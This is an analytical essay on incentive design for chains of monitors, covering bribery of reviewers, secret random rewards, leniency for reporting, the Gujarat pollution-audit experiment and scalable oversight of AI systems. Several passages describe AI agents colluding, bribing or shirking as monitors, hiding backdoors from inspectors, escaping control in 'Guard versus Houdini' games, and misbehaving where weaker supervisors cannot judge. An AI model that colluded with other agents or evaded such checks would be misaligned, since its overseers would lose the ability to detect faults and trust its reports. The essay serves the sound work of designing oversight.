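Suppose a worker gains 10 by knowingly submitting a faulty change and loses 20 if the reviewer reports it. If the reviewer hides the fault, the overseer later discovers this half the time, and the reviewer then forfeits its reward. A reviewer with a reward of 20 therefore loses 10 on average by staying silent and accepts only a bribe above 10, while a reviewer with no reward accepts any bribe.

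The overseer could give every reviewer a reward of 20, or give half of them 20 and the other half nothing. The table shows the worker's average result from misbehaving, ignoring the tiny amount by which an offer must exceed the minimum.

| Worker's offer | Every reviewer has a reward of 20 | Half have 20 and half have nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | −10 |
| Just above 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Just above 10 | 0 | 0 |

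A small offer wins over the reviewers with no reward, but the others refuse it and report the worker. A large offer always works but uses up the worker's whole gain. The worker never profits from misbehaving under either policy, but the random one costs the overseer an average of 10 per reviewer instead of 20. The best possible distribution, which gives half of the reviewers nothing and the rest varying rewards between 0 and 20, costs only about 6.1. All of this depends on keeping the rewards secret, because a worker that could see them would bribe the unrewarded reviewers for almost nothing and gain nearly 10 each time.

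This goal is more modest than Strulovici's no-bribe condition, which requires the reward to cover the accused's whole punishment. A reviewer with a reward of 20 would still take a bribe of 11. The policy works by making misconduct unprofitable once the worker has paid the reviewer to stay silent.

Ortner and Chassang give the real example of Operation Ampscam, in which New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them to approve poor work. A contractor could not be sure whether a bribe would be accepted or lead to an arrest.

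Secret rewards can also backfire. Some monitors dislike lying more than others, and the worker may already be unsure how much a given monitor dislikes it. Suppose a monitor accepts a bribe with probability (z/20)², where z is the bribe minus the monitor's expected loss, which is half its reward. If every monitor has a reward of 10, a bribe of 15 succeeds 25% of the time. If half have a reward of 20 and half have none, it succeeds 31% of the time on average, because the unrewarded monitors accept it 56% of the time and the others 6%. If the probability were instead the square root of z/20, random rewards would lower the success rate from 71% to 68%. The overseer would therefore need to know something about how much its monitors dislike lying before choosing between equal and random rewards.

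The number of reports depends on how often workers misbehave and on how often monitors accept bribes, so a rise in reports after a change of policy can accompany either more misconduct or less. Ortner and Chassang show that an overseer can learn more by comparing monitors with different rewards under a single policy. Suppose equal numbers of monitors have rewards of 0, 10 and 20, and report misconduct in 1%, 2% and 4% of cases respectively. Those with rewards of 0 or 20 report misconduct in 2.5% of cases on average, compared with 2.3% for all monitors, so moving a few monitors from 10 to 0 and 20 in equal numbers should reduce misconduct without raising the average reward. The method assumes that workers can't see the rewards and that the change is small.

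### Responses that do not reveal the report

A worker that can't buy a monitor's silence may still threaten it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose responding less predictably to reports, and the payoffs in one of their examples show how unpredictable the response has to be. A worker gains 5 by misbehaving and loses 10 if the overseer intervenes. When the overseer intervenes against a guilty worker, the monitor gains 4 if it reported the misconduct and 1 if it didn't. The worker can harm the monitor afterwards, but loses 20 for each unit of harm it inflicts.

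If the overseer intervenes whenever the monitor reports misconduct, and only then, the worker can silence the monitor by threatening to cause slightly more than 4 units of harm in response to an intervention. The overseer then never intervenes, and the worker never has to carry out its threat.

The best policy for these payoffs is to intervene in 50% of cases after a report of misconduct and in about 5.2% after a clean report. A worker that misbehaves then has two options:

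- It can let the monitor report. It has a 50% chance of losing 10, so it loses 5 on average.
- It can threaten about 4.3 units of harm, which is enough to silence the monitor. The overseer still intervenes in 5.2% of cases. Each time, the worker loses 10 and spends about 87 on carrying out the threat, so it again loses 5 on average.

Both options cancel the gain from misbehaving, but the overseer sometimes intervenes against an honest worker. In code review this could do little harm, since the intervention might only be a delay for further tests. Random delays would also help hide planted faults, which the overseer must remove even if the reviewer approves them.

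An overseer is unlikely to know these payoffs. If it receives no complaints, the workers may be honest or the monitors may be afraid. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first bringing the two intervention rates close enough together for monitors to start complaining, then raising both in proportion. The same protection could shelter monitors that make false accusations out of malice.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

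A large field experiment has tested some of these ideas together. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit yearly audits, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years. The reform had four parts:

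1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the roughly 24,000 that other plants reported paying. The usual price was too low to cover the cost of taking all the required readings.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the percentage but not which readings.
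4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran unannounced back-checks at plants outside the reform, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
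|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of audit readings within the limit over back-checks, all pollutants (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the reform, so the improvement wasn't only due to better auditors joining it.

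Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because all three began together. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when the accuracy bonus began a year later. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed at that point. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone. Without back-checks, for example, auditors might simply keep the higher pay or pass it back to the plants.

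No one planted pollution in this experiment. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's contract and argue that back-checks could replace it because pollution varies naturally, so an auditor can't guess the right reading. The same approach could work for code that often contains faults. An overseer could have a second reviewer repeat a random sample of reviews and reward the first reviewer according to how well the two agree. If faults are rare, two reviewers that approve everything without reading it would almost always agree, so the overseer would need to plant faults to expose them.

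Back-checks also depend on honest back-checkers. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks had some independence because they never audited this class of plant in the ordinary system. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains might shrink over a longer period if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

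## A final check with its own reason to report

The Gujarat reform depended on back-checkers who were willing to contradict the auditors. A monitoring chain depends in the same way on whoever examines the last monitor's work. If the overseer examines that work itself often enough, backward induction leads every monitor to check.

### How the induction reverses

Suppose the overseer of the billing-code chain examines a random 25% of level 3's audits and, like a monitor, notices shirking half the time. Level 3 expects to lose 2.5 by shirking (0.25 × 0.5 × 20) and 2 by checking, so it checks. Level 2 foresees this and expects to lose 10 by shirking, so it checks too, and so does level 1. Examining any share above 20% would have the same effect.

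Without side payments, this is the only equilibrium. Whatever the other monitors do, level 3 does better by checking. That leaves level 2 with only one best choice, which in turn leaves level 1 with only one. With a random audit depth, this equilibrium cannot be the only one, because universal shirking is always an equilibrium too.

The overseer can combine the two methods to save work. Out of 1,000 reviews, it might send a random 25% to level 2, send 25% of those audits to level 3, and examine 25% of level 3's audits itself. Each monitor then has a 25% chance of being checked by someone who will actually do the check, which is enough. The overseer examines about 16 cases, compared with 250 if it checked the reviewers directly. The known maximum depth isn't a problem, because the overseer comes last and has its own reason to check.

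Side payments can undo the result cheaply. Level 3 prefers checking by a margin of only 0.5, so a payment slightly above that would persuade it to shirk, and level 2 would save 2 by then shirking safely. A monitor might also pay the next one to hide proof of its shirking. To stop that with penalties alone when all three monitors work on every case, the overseer needs larger penalties at later levels:

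- Level 1 loses 20 if level 2 reports it, so level 2 must expect to lose at least 20 by hiding the proof. Level 3 would discover this half the time, so the penalty has to be 40.
- Level 2 would then pay up to 40 for level 3's silence. The overseer examines a quarter of level 3's audits and notices hidden proof half the time, so level 3's penalty has to be 320.

The penalties rise from level to level, as in Strulovici's chains, but here they stop rising at the overseer if nobody can bribe it.

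### A human examiner

A person is the obvious choice for the final check, and most organisations already rely on one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. The paper also describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone, but which needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same 76% reliability. Those reviews were meant to catch errors. Deterring monitors from shirking can take far fewer reviews, as the 16 cases above show, but only if the monitors respond to the threat of review.

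The examiner also needs a motive to report. An owner loses money when customers pay twice, but an employee who examines audits for the owner may not, and is then another last monitor without a motive. Even an owner has to commit in advance to examining audits, as with random audits, because they will find nothing while the chain works.

People can also be misled by the system they are examining. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a person or a weaker model judged answers from a stronger one. Judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposite answers than when they questioned a single model that had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the single model obscured the relevant evidence. The paper proposes that a person should accept an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each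 with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If each check missed half of false claims independently of the others, ten checks together would miss about one in a thousand.

An examiner who reads only the last monitor's report is also limited to what that monitor passed on. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove that when each judge in a stack sees only what the previous judge passed on, later judges have no more information than earlier ones. This limit doesn't apply if a later judge inspects the original work, so the examiner of the billing code should open the code and the monitors' logs.

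### Outcomes that come to light later

An overseer could instead wait for customers to complain and then penalise the last monitor for the faults it let through. This needs no examiner, but faults may be rare and many never come to light. Suppose 1% of changes contain a fault when they reach the last monitor, which would find half of these faults by checking, and half of the faults it lets through eventually surface. Checking then saves the monitor from a penalty in only 0.25% of cases, so the penalty has to be at least 800 to justify a cost of 2. The last monitor has even less reason to check if the earlier monitors improve. If only 0.1% of changes arrived with a fault, the penalty would have to be at least 8,000.

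Sharing the proceeds of good work is not a simple substitute. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, studies a supervising agent that receives a share, β, of a team's measured output. The supervisor can spend resources on making the measurement more accurate, but this does not change the average output. It chooses to spend

m = βσ√(Gr/2k),

where σ²G is the noise in the measurement before any monitoring, k is the cost of monitoring and r is the supervisor's dislike of risk. If r is zero, so is m. The supervisor monitors only to make its own pay less uncertain. Ray suggests that a machine might dislike risk because a very low payoff could exhaust its budget and shut it down. A model trained only to maximise its average score would have no such reason to monitor.

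### Evidence that the agents cannot alter

Some rules can be enforced automatically, without a guardian. Hurwicz mentions devices in car parks that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. A software equivalent would reject any approval unless an automatic log showed that the monitor had opened the file. The PROVE training described earlier applied a similar rule, scoring agents on whether they had received the complete log.

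Signals from inside a model may also help, since they are harder to fake than its words. Mason and Anand asked four small models 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. The models reported more confidence in their made-up answers than in their correct ones. A better signal was entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Checking the 20% of answers that were most suspicious by this measure, and replacing any fabrications with refusals, raised accuracy from 75.8% to 86.7%. Choosing which answers to check by their length raised it to 82.8%. But the signal was reversed for citations, which the models invented fluently. It is also unknown whether deliberate training could teach a model to produce misleading signals, and an overseer that based rewards on these signals would give the model an incentive to produce misleading ones.

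Evidence of this kind covers only what the overseer thought to record. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested ways of detecting whether an AI assistant had leaked one customer's data to another. Xu ran the same request again with the first customer's data changed, then compared the two answers. Comparing only the information the customer had asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that information, but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of harmless answers, because a model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

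### Payment and leniency for reporting

Competition authorities give conspirators a reason to report one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a cartel of truck manufacturers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The paper proposes similar rules for AI agents. The first agent to report collusion and hand over its logs would escape the penalty, and those that reported later would receive less leniency. An overseer could also pay bounties to other agents, or deploy agents whose only task is to look for collusion.

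Any reward for accusations encourages false ones. If a report earns 20 unless the overseer exposes it as false, and the overseer exposes half of false reports, the penalty for a false report must exceed 20 to deter it. If the overseer exposes only a fifth, the penalty must exceed 80. Idowu and colleagues warn that AI agents may support their reports with summaries or internal signals that are hard to verify, and that investigating false reports could overwhelm the system.

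Agents might also take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards, which limits how large a reward can be. Suppose level 1 loses 20 when level 2 reports it for shirking. Without any later check, the reward for reporting must be at least 20 to rule out a bribe. But with a reward of 20, level 1 could deliberately skip its review and hand over the proof, and level 2 could collect the reward and compensate level 1 for the penalty. Together they would gain the 4 they saved on checking. Staging a lapse this way is unprofitable only if the reward is 16 or less.

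No reward can prevent both bribery and staging on its own, but a reward combined with a later check can. If level 2 also expects to lose at least 5 by hiding proof, a reward of 15 is enough to prevent the bribe and too small to make staging worthwhile. If the later check has a one-in-eight chance of exposing hidden proof, a penalty of 40 creates an expected loss of 5.

Retaliation is another obstacle, because agents that remember who reported them can refuse to cooperate with the informer later. Idowu and colleagues describe a pricing rule by Banerjee that guarantees the income of the first firm to abandon a cartel if its rivals then cut their prices to punish it. In theory the guarantee breaks up the cartel without the authority having to pay. For a monitor, the equivalent would be protection from bad ratings by the agents it reports. Leniency is also a weaker incentive if developers can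 easily reset or replace an agent, since the agent then has little to fear from a future penalty. And an agent that learned to collude through training, without recognising what it does as collusion, may have nothing to confess.

### A monitor trained to value honest reports

Hurwicz calls guardians "intervenors" if their ethical standards rule out corruption and they have the power to restrain the guardians below them. He gives conscientious judges as an example and thinks such people exist but are rare. An AI developer could try to train the last monitor to be an intervenor. Such a monitor would also meet Strulovici's condition that some agents must care about the truth itself.

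Training has an advantage over payment because the monitor would still check when nobody was watching, but it is hard to know whether the training worked. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) summarises research in which strong models supervised by weaker ones appeared to do what their supervisors expected but misbehaved in areas the supervisors could not judge. The problem became worse as the difference in ability grew. So if an overseer rewards honesty only where it can verify it, the monitor may be honest only there. Planted cases can reveal some of this dishonesty, but only for faults the overseer knows how to plant.

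Checking just over a fifth of cases is enough if the other monitors know about it, but the monitor has to choose those cases at random. If it checked only the easy ones, level 2 could shirk on the difficult ones.

### Closing the chain into a circle

Hurwicz's circle of guards has no last guard. In his example, guard 1 protects a treasure and also watches guard 3, who watches guard 2, who watches guard 1. He says the circle succeeds if watching means "being successful in creating truthful behavior". That condition assumes away most of the problem because it doesn't explain why anyone in the circle would watch.

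The circle has the same two weaknesses as the pair of auditors who check each other, given the usual costs and penalties and a single check that covers all of a guard's duties. It is an equilibrium for every guard to shirk, and the guards prefer it. If they act in sequence, someone must also check that guard 1 watched guard 3, so the circle still has a last check wherever the process stops.

Strulovici objects that the guards could also collude. Guard 1 can offer to overlook guard 3's shirking if guard 3 overlooks guard 2's, which leaves guard 2 free to be lenient with guard 1. All three gain without having to exchange money. In a one-way chain, level 1 has no such favour to offer level 3. Strulovici adds that in practice people rarely monitor their own monitors, even indirectly.

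One reliable guard would make the circle work. If guard 3 always checks, guard 2 has to check, and then guard 1 does too. But this is the reversed induction again, and it would work just as well if guard 1 didn't watch guard 3.

Hurwicz's more practical examples also rely on somebody at the top with a separate motive. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corrupt police, and have reason to, because they suffer from the corruption. In the bribery case described earlier, senior judicial officials organised a sting that led to the arrest of the agency's corrupt members. He thinks they acted out of self-interest, since the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Such a motive may be weaker when there is nothing to expose, and it could tempt an ambitious official to exaggerate.

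### How many levels to use when the overseer is weaker

So far, extra levels have saved the overseer work, but they may also help it supervise a system more capable than itself. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study a process in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger AI becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the system the overseer wants to control.

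The model treats each step as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, which tries to escape control. Both have Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are their ratings in that game. Oversight succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step. More steps make each gap in ability smaller but add more chances to fail.

Suppose the target system is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, while a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability. The table shows the overall chance of success. The last column also assumes that each Guard shirks 10% of the time and always loses when it does, a failure of motive that the model leaves out.

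| Steps | Success at each step | Success at every step | With 10% shirking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 20.3% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 31.9% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 33.3% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.6% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 86.3% | 23.0% | 8.0% |

Four steps are best when every Guard tries, but three are best when some shirk. Without the 400-point advantage, a single step would be best, although it would succeed only 1% of the time. Extra levels therefore help only if, between systems of similar ability, detecting misbehaviour is easier than getting away with it.

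Engels and colleagues estimated ratings from games between language models, using scores from a public ranking of chatbots as a measure of general ability. They then calculated the best number of steps for a 400-point gap, at which a chess player would expect to lose ten games in eleven. The chance of success was:

- 13.5% in Mafia, where five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy;
- 51.7% in Debate, where two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses;
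- 10.0% in Backdoor Code, where one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it;
- 9.4% in Wargames, a simulation in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

The result for Debate is barely better than guessing, which would succeed half the time. Success generally fell further as the target system became stronger. In Backdoor Code, which is closest to reviewing billing code, two steps worked best for mid-sized gaps and one step for larger gaps. More capable models produced more working backdoors, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard.

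These figures are rough because the researchers told the models to deceive, tested only single steps, and multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent. They note that mistakes in a real chain could affect later steps. The calculation also assumes that every Guard is trusted. Even a highly capable Guard would break the chain if it took a side payment from the next system or certified that system without checking it.

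### Ability and motive

Xu's experiment shows how an overseer might tell whether monitors lack information or fail to use it. Nine models, all now well over a year old, read conversations and decided whether an answer contained another customer's data. When the leaked value looked just like the right one, the conversation held no clue, and the models did no better than chance. When the value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, a 20-line program was right every time, but the models averaged about 60% accuracy.

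Telling the models to check whether the value suited the question raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the conversation held no clue, this instruction left them at chance, and so did asking them to imagine a second run of the request. Giving them a real second run and a rule for comparing the two runs raised accuracy to 90.0%. Xu concludes that the models mostly lacked information or a procedure, not ability. The experiment did not vary rewards, so it cannot rule out that better incentives would also have made the models look more carefully.

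A final examiner that cannot recognise shirking also weakens the motives of the monitors below it. What deters a monitor is the difference between its chance of a penalty when it shirks and when it checks. If the examiner's average accuracy on the two kinds of case is A, this difference is 2A − 1. With a cost of 2 and a penalty of 20, the overseer must examine at least this share of the last monitor's work:

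0.1/(2A − 1).

An examiner that judged audits as accurately as Xu's models judged leaks before the hint would have to examine 56% of audits to deter shirking. With the models' accuracy after the hint, examining 15% would be enough. If the examiner's accuracy were below 55%, even examining every audit would not deter shirking, and the chain would unravel from the end although the overseer was fully motivated to look.
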